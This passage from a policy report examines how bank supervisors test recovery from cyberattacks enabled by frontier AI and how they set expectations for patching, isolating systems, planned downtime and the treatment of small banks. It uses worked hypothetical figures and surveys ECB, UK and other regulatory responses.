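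The committee's tolerance applies to the financial system, while each bank also sets tolerances for its own services. If six banks each tolerate 24 hours without outgoing payments and all six are down for 20 hours, each stays within its own tolerance, but payments due that afternoon arrive late. Conversely, one bank may need three days to recover without breaching the committee's tolerance if its payments go out by another route the same afternoon. Participants in the 2024 test did not fully understand the committee's tolerance, according to Wiles, so a supervisor should explain it before asking firms to measure themselves against it.

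The tolerance allows a bank to recover late if rushing would do more harm, so any late bank can claim this exception. To tell a justified delay from a slow recovery, the supervisor can ask the bank what harm an earlier restart would have caused and what it did for customers in the meantime. A bank could answer both questions well by showing, for example, that a third of its payee records were still in doubt and that it gave emergency overdrafts to people waiting for wages.

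Without a pass mark, nobody can judge whether 12 hours is good enough. But publishing one gives firms a reason to report nine hours when they expect 12, and they are more willing to admit weaknesses in an exploratory exercise. The supervisor can avoid much of this problem by publicly comparing the sector's combined result with the committee's tolerance and discussing each bank's result with that bank in private.

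### A recovery that takes 35 hours

A hypothetical bank has ten hours to restore its payments after an attacker alters its records at 08:00. Staff take two hours to detect the attack and three to contain it (stop it from spreading). They need 18 hours to rebuild the payment system from clean copies and 12 to reconcile the bank's records with those of other banks.

*recovery time = 2 + 3 + 18 + 12 = 35 hours*

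The bank misses the tolerance by 25 hours. The table shows what would happen if it improved different stages.

| Improvement | Recovery time | Result against a 10-hour tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 hours | 25 hours late |
| Instant detection | 33 hours | 23 hours late |
| Instant detection and containment | 30 hours | 20 hours late |
| Rebuilding in half the time | 26 hours | 16 hours late |
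| Rebuilding and reconciliation in half the time | 20 hours | 10 hours late |

Faster detection can't close the gap. It would save at most two hours directly, and it could also shorten reconciliation by giving the attacker less time to alter records. If reconciliation time were proportional to the time before containment, instant detection would cut that from five hours to three, and reconciliation from 12 hours to about seven. The bank would still take about 28 hours to recover, nearly three times the tolerance.

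Improving only one stage would not be enough. Even if the bank could rebuild instantly, the other stages would take 17 hours. With detection and containment unchanged, the bank would have to rebuild and reconcile in five hours instead of 30.

The alternative is to make the most important payments without waiting for the full recovery. The Bank of England asked in July whether certain critical systems should have a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. If such a facility had its own trustworthy records and could start four hours after containment, essential payments would resume at hour nine, an hour before the deadline. Faster detection would then matter, because if staff took four hours to notice the attack instead of two, payments would resume at hour 11 and the bank would miss the deadline.

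A bank needs different kinds of evidence for these figures. A threat-led penetration test can show how long staff take to detect an intruder and begin containing the attack, but only a timed recovery can show how long rebuilding and reconciliation take. A bank that has done only one of these has to guess the rest, and without a timed recovery it is guessing 30 of the 35 hours.

### When several banks recover at once

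All these times assume that help is available as soon as the bank needs it. If six identical banks suffer the attack together and all need the same specialist firm during the 18-hour rebuild, they may have to queue, because the firm in this example can help only two banks at a time.

| Banks | Rebuilding starts | Rebuilding ends | Payments restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | Hour 5 | Hour 23 | Hour 35 |
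| Next two | Hour 23 | Hour 41 | Hour 53 |
| Last two | Hour 41 | Hour 59 | Hour 71 |

Each bank would correctly report 35 hours if tested alone, but when all six are attacked together, the last two need more than twice as long. If all six detected the attack instantly, each would finish only two hours earlier. If the specialist firm could help three banks at a time, the last ones would finish at hour 53, which is 18 hours earlier.

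Shared providers can slow every bank at once, even without a queue. Each bank might spend six of its 18 hours copying backup data from a cloud provider at full speed. If the six banks had to share that capacity, copying would take 36 hours and each bank would recover at hour 65. The provider may be able to add capacity, so it is worth asking the provider about this during the test. The Bank of England's worst-case scenario for frontier AI includes suppliers that can't support all affected clients at once. The FCA asks firms whether they have tested their backup systems for a disruption in which other firms rely on the same backup provider.

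A supervisor can collect each bank's list of outside helpers before the test and add up the hours each helper would have to work across all the banks. If a helper can't supply that many hours, the supervisor should recalculate the banks' recovery times assuming they have to queue for help, instead of accepting the times they reported.

### Testing the authorities

Authorities may also have to help with a recovery by warning other banks, extending the payment day, lending money and telling the public what is happening. Business Quarter reports that the UK has scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how its financial authorities would coordinate their responses to concurrent incidents involving frontier AI. The exercise follows October's industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider.

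*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI attacks. The G7 is a useful setting because its members include the United States, whose government cut off foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models in June. A British or EU exercise can include such an order in its scenario, but only an exercise with American officials can show whether they would consult their allies before issuing one.

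The EU has a standing systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). The ESRB recommended it in 2021, and the European Supervisory Authorities announced in July 2024 that they would set it up. A secretariat supports the framework, a forum tests and develops it, and a crisis group brings the authorities together during an incident. Each authority keeps its own powers, so the framework can speed up a joint decision but can't impose one.

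An exercise for authorities needs to be timed as much as a bank's recovery test does. Under DORA's reporting rules, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the first notification arrives five hours into an attack, the supervisor takes two hours to confirm it, and authorities in several countries take three more to agree on a warning, other banks hear after ten hours. That is too late for many of them if the attack spreads within a few hours. An exercise that gives officials a complete picture at the start would not reveal this delay.

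Observers should record when each authority first had the information it needed, when it made its decision and when the banks learned of it. An authority that judges its own performance has the same incentive to rate itself generously as a bank filling in a questionnaire. A central bank from another country could act as an independent observer, since it would understand the decisions and have little stake in the result.

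### How tests go wrong

Voluntary participation can make a sector look stronger than it is. In a sector where 12 of 20 banks (60%) are well prepared, about 73% of participants will be well prepared if 90% of the prepared banks accept an invitation and only half of the others do. But volunteers may speak more openly than banks ordered to attend, which is an advantage in a test meant for learning. A supervisor can keep that advantage by leaving the workshops voluntary while requiring every bank to complete a short timed recovery.

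Another problem is that firms can rehearse their answers. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, reports that a UK industry taskforce has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, for firms to prepare and test themselves with. This practice is valuable, but a supervisor who used the same scenarios would partly be testing memory. Changing the time of day, removing a key manager or making the first backup fail shows whether staff understand the plan or have only learned the order of events. The scenarios also predate the models that most concern supervisors now, because Breeden's letter is dated 1 April 2026, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

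About 15 months will pass between the launch of CORST26 and the publication of its findings, so firms that didn't take part may wait that long to learn from them. Analysing a whole sector takes time, but a bank whose backup fails to load shouldn't have to wait for the results. CBEST handles urgent matters better, because regulators hear immediately about any issue relevant to their work and can act before the test ends. Regulators running a stress test could also act early, by sending all firms an anonymous warning within days if several participants share a weakness.

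Some findings never lead to real improvement. A bank can report that it has closed 45 of 50 findings while one of the remaining five still leaves its payment system open to attack. The Bank of England's review of the 2025 tests calls for firms to check that repairs work and have reduced their exposure, not just record that they were made. The most convincing evidence that a repair works comes from repeating the part of the test that the firm failed. Supervisors can schedule the repeat when they deliver the findings, so that nobody has to remember to arrange it a year later.

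The most detailed results are also the most dangerous to publish. Criminals could use a list of banks that can't detect an intruder to choose targets, and so could a spy who stole the supervisor's files. The Bank's review doesn't name firms and combines its findings into broad areas, so outsiders can't tell which firm did worst. It counts 469 successful tactics across the 13 tests, or about 36 per test.

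Too much secrecy is also harmful, because banks can't learn from weaknesses they never hear about and the public can't judge whether supervisors are doing their job. A supervisor could publish how many participants recovered within ten hours, a day and three days, provided the groups are large enough to hide individual banks. It can share technical details through a restricted channel with firms that need them to make repairs. It should keep the full reports on systems separate from its ordinary email and files, so that an attacker who breaks into those can't read the results of every test.

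## Resetting what supervisors expect of institutions

The ECB asked banks for changes without waiting for a new test. On 7 July 2026, the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's significant banks.

### The ECB's letter and the action plans

*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) asked each bank to assess how the new threat affects it and to write an action plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Banks had nearly four months, until 31 October, to send the plan to their Joint Supervisory Team, which consists of the ECB and national staff who supervise them day to day.

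In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster, detect intruders better and check that they still have adequate control over their suppliers. They should start with the systems attackers can reach from outside, then deal with cloud and internal systems. The longer-term measures include replacing technology that vendors no longer support and improving recovery.

Buch also told banks to address open findings from earlier inspections and the 2024 stress test without delay. Some weaknesses from that test had evidently remained open for about two years, while attackers' tools improved a great deal.

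To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It will also consider, case by case, whether to adjust inspections and in-depth reviews. A bank may get more time to fix older findings that fall outside the letter's priorities if fixing them would tie up its technology risk staff.

The ECB is still reviewing the plans. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated 9 November, says supervisors are looking for areas to improve and good practices to share. Buch gave much the same account on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

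Comparing banks' plans can reveal problems that no single plan would, such as 30 banks all intending to call the same security firm in an emergency. The plans are weaker evidence of how quickly banks will patch, because a bank can assign people and dates to faster patching and still take three weeks. The ECB could check for improvement by asking each bank for its remediation times before the plan and six months into it.

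### How authorities answer the same questions

In the UK, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury had addressed similar issues in their joint statement of 15 May. In November the regulators went further and proposed guidance on preparing for cyberattacks and recovering from them, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026). The consultation is open until 26 February 2027. The regulators also published non-binding AI practices outside the consultation, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

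Authorities agree that banks should patch faster, but they do not say how fast. Buch asked for procedures that let urgent fixes through quickly and for supplier contracts that reflect them. Under the UK statement, firms should repair flaws more quickly, more often and at scale while limiting the operational risks. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are more specific about method. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) proposes that banks look into automated patching for high-risk systems, with clear criteria, enough testing and a way to restore the old version. Banks should aim to extend this to their backup systems. This matters for recovery because switching to an unpatched backup reintroduces the flaw.

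None of these texts gives a deadline in hours or days. The closest that Crisanto and colleagues found was voluntary guidance from the UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which expects remediation times to shrink from weeks to days and, in some cases, hours.

Buch placed the main responsibility on boards and asked them to judge whether budgets, staffing and tools are sufficient for faster patching. The UK statement calls for boards to have "sufficient understanding" of frontier AI risks, which is hard to test. The November proposals would make cyber security a board-level responsibility, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026). Canada's bank supervisor expects directors to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect prevention, detection, response and recovery. This is easier to check than directors' understanding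 because a supervisor can read the board's papers. A useful board paper would give the bank's last ten remediation times and name the person who can shut down payments at night.

The ECB and the ESAs want banks to prepare to recover from several systems failing together. Buch suggested exercises that simulate high-speed attacks, zero-days that compromise many systems, destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud service. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed, and is developing a new framework for testing response and recovery. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the ECB fear AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had thought, and are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

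Buch reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource. Banks should also know whether their suppliers are ready to patch faster. Australia's prudential regulator warns that a foreign government's decision about an AI provider could stop a bank's critical processes, a risk that the European texts on suppliers mostly leave out.

Few authorities offer institutions relief. The ECB's postponed questionnaire is the clearest example of such relief, and the UK joint statement contains nothing comparable. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has set up a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. BaFin aims to respond faster to new developments, but shorter inspections also take up less of a bank's time. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for regulators to review their approach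 in light of industry feedback.

The ESRB can't impose requirements on banks, so it addressed much of its warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (ESRB, 2026), to the authorities that can. It asks them to ensure that boards are committed, responsibilities are clear and banks invest enough. It also wants them to reduce inequalities between the EU and the countries where AI developers are based, between attackers and defenders, and between well-resourced institutions and the rest. The ESRB's board will reassess the risks every quarter.

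### Patch at once, test first or isolate

The ESRB describes a dilemma behind the call for speed. If too many critical patches arrive together, banks may have to choose between leaving flaws open and testing less, which risks an outage. A bank can compare the expected costs of the two. Patching at once is cheaper if

*chance of attack during testing × cost of attack > chance of a faulty patch × cost of the outage*

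Suppose a bank needs three days to test a patch for its payment gateway. Installing the patch at once carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost €30 million, which is an expected cost of €600,000. A successful attack would cost €50 million, so waiting has the same expected cost if the chance of such an attack during the three days is 1.2%.

If attackers usually need two months to write an exploit, the chance of a breach while the bank tests a patch might be 0.1%. Waiting then costs €50,000 on average, and the bank should test first. If attackers need 12 hours and the chance is 5%, waiting costs €2.5 million on average, and the bank should patch at once. A testing policy that was sensible in 2019 can therefore be wrong now, even if the bank's systems haven't changed.

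The bank can also isolate the system by cutting its outside connections while staff test the patch. The table compares the expected costs for three systems, assuming for simplicity that testing finds every fault and isolation stops every attack.

| System | Patch at once | Test for three days | Isolate while testing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer server open to the internet | 2% × €10m = €200,000 | 5% × €50m = €2.5m | €50,000 | Isolate |
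| Payment gateway | 2% × €30m = €600,000 | 5% × €50m = €2.5m | €12m | Patch at once |
| Internal reporting system | 2% × €5m = €100,000 | 0.1% × €20m = €20,000 | €300,000 | Test first |

Isolation does the least harm for the file-transfer server because staff can send files another way for three days. It is a poor choice for the gateway because it would certainly stop payments, whereas immediate patching only might. If a patch has a 2% chance of being faulty, isolation is better than immediate patching only if it does less than a fiftieth of the harm that an outage from a faulty patch would do. It must also do less harm than the expected harm from an attack.

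If no patch exists, the bank must either isolate the system or leave it running. It should still disconnect the file-transfer server from the internet. Based on the bank's own costs, it should keep the gateway open and monitor it closely unless the chance of an attack over the three days is above 24%.

All these figures are invented, but a bank can replace many of them with its own. It can find in its records how many of its last 200 patches caused an incident and how long those incidents lasted. The chance of attack is the hardest to estimate, but the bank only needs to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. For the gateway, a bank that puts the chance between 2% and 10% should patch at once, wherever in that range the true figure lies.

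The result for the file-transfer server is less certain. If isolation still lets through one attack in ten, perhaps because a supplier's connection stays open, the expected cost of isolating the server rises to €300,000, and patching at once becomes cheaper. Neither measure removes an attacker who is already inside, so the bank also has to look for signs of an earlier break-in.

### Making the choice easier

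A shorter test can cost less than any of the three options. Suppose a six-hour automated test of the gateway patch catches 80% of faults, and the 5% chance of attack is spread evenly over the three days. The faults it misses would cost €120,000 on average, and the risk of attack during the six hours would add about €210,000. The total, about €330,000, is just over half the cost of patching immediately.

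Being able to restore the old version quickly also helps. If this cut the cost of a faulty patch from €30 million to €3 million, patching the gateway at once would cost €60,000 on average, and the break-even chance of attack would fall from 1.2% to 0.12%. The bank could then patch quickly without knowing much about the attackers. Supervisors who want faster patching should therefore ask how long it takes to reverse a patch as well as to install one. A patch that corrupts data is an exception, because restoring the old program doesn't restore the data.

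The number of patches a bank must install matters as much as how it handles each one. Crisanto and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If 1% of those affected a bank, and each patch independently had a 2% chance of causing an outage, installing all 100 patches without testing would have about an 87% chance of causing at least one outage. Skipping tests can make sense for one urgent patch, but it can cause regular outages when nearly every patch is urgent.

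Each bank's calculation also leaves out the harm to others. If 12 banks install the same faulty patch on the same evening, they all lose their gateways at once. If six of them waited 12 hours to see how the others fared, only six would lose their gateways, but the six that waited would be open to attack for longer. A supervisor would need good grounds for asking some banks to take that risk for the sake of the sector. Sharing the first reports of a bad patch within an hour is an easier way to limit the damage, and it doesn't require any bank to delay patching.

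Supervisors could also mistake outages caused by rushed patches for an attack. Suppose several large banks lose services in the same week while hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found. A supervisor who took this for a wave of attacks might tell banks to patch even faster, which would make the outages worse if rushed patches were causing them. To tell the two apart, supervisors could add questions to their incident reports on whether the outage followed an emergency patch and whether the bank had shortened its usual tests.

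### Existing rules or new ones

Most authorities think their existing rules are sufficient. Buch based her requests on DORA, the ESAs present their list of measures as examples, and the UK authorities did not intend their May statement to create new expectations. Crisanto and colleagues found the same approach in the other jurisdictions they reviewed.

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. Banks that don't yet meet the existing rules would gain little from new ones, and the staff who would have to interpret new rules are often the ones who should be fixing old systems.

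A bank can comply with a rule written for slower attackers and still be unsafe. *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the FCA warned in the autumn that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks. A bank can read a requirement to scan for flaws "regularly" as every month, while its supervisor reads it as every day. The word needs to be clarified, which doesn't require a new law.

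One gap in the rules is that bank supervisors can't order a software company to write safer code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will oblige manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it doesn't apply in full until December 2027. Another gap concerns banks' own AI agents. Crisanto and colleagues recommend adding requirements for inventories and activity logs, limits on what an agent can reach, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop it. US regulators have begun asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand and colleagues.

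The UK's two-part approach has a practical advantage. Guidance on boards and recovery will probably still be valid in three years, so it is worth several months of consultation. Advice on how quickly attackers move could be out of date before a consultation closes, and regulators can revise it more easily if it isn't binding. But a bank short of money will put binding rules first, even if the advice is about the more urgent risk.

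### A deadline for patching or for protection

Supporters of a numerical deadline can point out that words like "accelerate" are vague. One bank might cut its remediation time from 30 days to 25 and another from 30 to three, and both could report that they had done what Buch asked. A number lets supervisors compare banks and gives a bank's head of security a better case for a larger budget.

The break-even table shows the problem with applying a single patching target to every system. A rule that every severe flaw must be patched within 24 hours would suit the payment gateway. For the internal reporting system, it would raise the expected cost per patch from €20,000 to as much as €100,000. Over 200 such patches a year, the bank could lose up to €16 million for very little added safety. A bank could also meet a 95% target and still leave its most important systems until last.

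Buch's letter suggests a middle way. It says banks should review their risk appetite frameworks, in which boards set out how much risk they accept, and add measures and limits that reflect more frequent patching. Each bank would set its own limits, and its supervisor could question them. The weakness is that a bank might choose limits it already meets.

A deadline for protecting systems would fit the evidence better than a deadline for patching them. When a patch is released for a severe flaw in an internet-facing system, a supervisor could expect the bank to install it, block the vulnerable route or isolate the system within 12 hours. A bank that does none of these should record who decided to leave the system running, and why. A bank that has not installed the patch would still have to do so, by a date that depends on how long the temporary protection can last.

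A 12-hour limit matches the central estimate of when attacks begin, so a bank that used all 12 hours would have no margin. Six hours would be safer but would need more staff on call at night. A supervisor could start with 12 hours and tighten the limit for the few systems whose failure could stop payments.

### Is planned downtime a failure?

Faster patching means more interruptions, because banks must restart many systems to install a patch. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, which argues that planned downtime should count as evidence of responsible security rather than as an operational failure.

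The argument is sound as far as incentives go. If a supervisor treats two hours of maintenance like two hours of breakdown, a bank can improve its record by putting off patches. It will look reliable until an attacker exploits a flaw it has not patched.

Customers, however, can't pay during either kind of outage. If a bank closes its payment service for two hours every fortnight, the service is unavailable for 52 hours a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the timing, since two hours early on a Sunday morning delay far fewer payments than one hour at noon on payday. A supervisor can accept planned downtime if the bank announces it beforehand, chooses a quiet time and keeps another way to make urgent payments. The supervisor should still count those hours against the bank's impact tolerance, because otherwise the bank could exclude any long repair by calling it planned.

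Emergency patches need slightly different treatment because a bank can't give a week's notice before fixing a flaw it learned about that day. The supervisor could accept an hour's notice if the two had agreed the procedure in advance.

Coordinating closures also matters. If 12 banks that use the same gateway all close at 03:00 on Sunday, a customer with accounts at two of them may be unable to use either. The banks could take turns for routine maintenance, but if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, delaying the fix would usually do more harm than closing at the same time.

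### What to ask of small institutions

Under DORA, institutions apply the rules in proportion to their size, risk profile and complexity, and the ESAs reject a "one-size-fits-all approach" to frontier AI. Australia's securities regulator and the Federal Reserve also stress proportionality. Part of the reason is that security can take up a much larger share of a small institution's budget. A security team and tools costing €2 million a year would take 0.1% of the budget of a bank with annual costs of €2 billion, but 10% of the budget of one with costs of €20 million.

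The case for giving small banks more time to patch is limited, because attackers who scan the whole internet for a flaw don't skip them. A small bank that patches after 30 days is open to the same attack as a large bank that takes as long, and more time doesn't make it safer. The ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect the stability of the system.

Proportionality therefore works better when applied to how much work a bank must do than to how quickly it must protect itself. A bank with ten internet-facing systems may need only a list of them and two people with the authority to disconnect them. One with 2,000 needs automated scanning and patching. Both can meet a 12-hour limit, and the small bank can do it without an AI tool or a 60-page plan. A supervisor could also ask small banks for shorter reports, joint exercises and less frequent tests.

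Many small banks leave patching to a shared technology supplier. If 50 of them use the same supplier, the supervisor can examine its remediation time once instead of sending 50 questionnaires. Each bank should still know whom to call at the supplier at night, and what it will do if nobody answers.

The ECB's letter and the postponed questionnaire concern only significant banks. National supervisors, which oversee the smaller banks, could offer similar relief. A small bank may need it more, since the same person may fill in the questionnaire and install the patches.

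### Unequal access to defensive AI

Authorities encourage banks to use AI for defence but don't require it. The UK statement asks firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can work as fast as the attacks. Buch suggested using AI-based tools where appropriate, with safeguards and human oversight. The ECB reports that over 90% of the banks it supervises use AI and 85% use generative AI. These figures cover uses such as fraud detection and customer service, so they don't show how many banks can use a frontier model to search their own systems for flaws.

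Access depends partly on where a bank is based and whom the developer selects. The ESRB wants EU institutions to have adequate and timely access, and warns that limiting it to certain kinds of institution or certain countries would fragment the single market. Developers can reasonably object that every additional user is another way for a dangerous model to leak. Sharing results reduces this conflict, and Australia's prudential regulator has encouraged organisations with early access to pass on what they learn about flaws and defences. In the United States, a presidential order created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws, and gave eligible operators, including banks, wider access to government security tools.

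A bank without access could also use an open model, though open models may be less capable and can raise other concerns. Anand and colleagues report that US regulators ask banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. A bank that used a Chinese model because it couldn't get access to an American one could therefore face more questions, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by judging results instead of tools. A bank that protects its systems within 12 hours without a frontier model has met the expectation, but owning the best model doesn't excuse a bank that takes three weeks. If a bank misses the limit because it can't get a tool, the supervisor still has to treat it as vulnerable, but the remedy may be help from the authorities or a shared service instead of a worse score. Crisanto and colleagues add that firms that neglected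 basic security shouldn't expect AI to make up for it.

### From a test result to a requirement

Suppose a supervisor tests the 12-hour limit at 20 banks by releasing a simulated gateway flaw at 18:00 on a Thursday. Thirteen banks protect the gateway in time. Four miss the limit because nobody on duty has the authority to shut down a payment service. Two miss it because a supplier runs the gateway and has three days to patch under its contract. The last bank misses it because it doesn't know it has a second gateway, and the supervisor had found the same gap in the bank's inventory two years earlier.

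| Result | Response to the banks concerned | Possible change for all banks |
|---|---|---|
| Four lack authority at night | Name someone and a deputy, then repeat the call unannounced within a month | Expect every bank to have such a person on duty |
| Two depend on a slow supplier | Renegotiate the contract, and block the route themselves until then | Expect contracts to match the protection limit |
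| One has an old, unrepaired gap | Worse score, a short inspection and a dated repair | None, because the existing expectation already covers it |

A new expectation makes sense for the weakness that four of the 20 banks share, because the others may also have it on a different night. The bank with the old gap needs enforcement instead, since another expectation for all 20 would punish the banks that had already complied.

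The supervisor should also look closely at the 13 successful banks. If three of them rushed the patch and caused day-long outages, the limit may be doing harm. The supervisor could keep the limit but require a tested way to reverse patches, or allow more time where a bank has already blocked the vulnerable route. Supervisors find it easier to tighten an expectation than to relax one, so it helps to state in advance which results would lead to a longer limit.

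Supervisors should also take care in how they use test results to score banks. In 2024 the ECB fed its stress test findings into its annual assessment of each bank. But if nearly three-quarters of banks already have poor scores, a board can't tell from one more poor score what is urgent. A specific finding, such as "the bank could not shut down its gateway for 19 hours", is more useful. Banks may also hide weaknesses in the next test if every failure lowers their score. The supervisor could record a first failure without changing the score, then lower it if the bank fails the repeat test. A failure that puts customers or other banks in immediate danger would lower the score the first time.

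Supervisors can also use test results to decide what to inspect. At the bank with the forgotten gateway, inspectors doing a full IT inspection would need a lot of time and might spend most of it on systems that work. An inspection modelled on BaFin's IT spotlights could cover only the inventory of internet-facing systems, and inspectors could check the bank's list against their own scan. US examiners may get more freedom to work this way. On 3 December the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, asked for comments on overhauling its IT examinations to cover AI agents, quantum computing and third-party risks, according to Data Governance Signal.

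Supervisors could ask less of banks that perform well. If a bank twice protects its gateway within six hours, with no outage, that is stronger evidence than a questionnaire could provide. The supervisor could then excuse the bank from part of the next questionnaire and send the inspectors to one of the seven banks that missed the limit.
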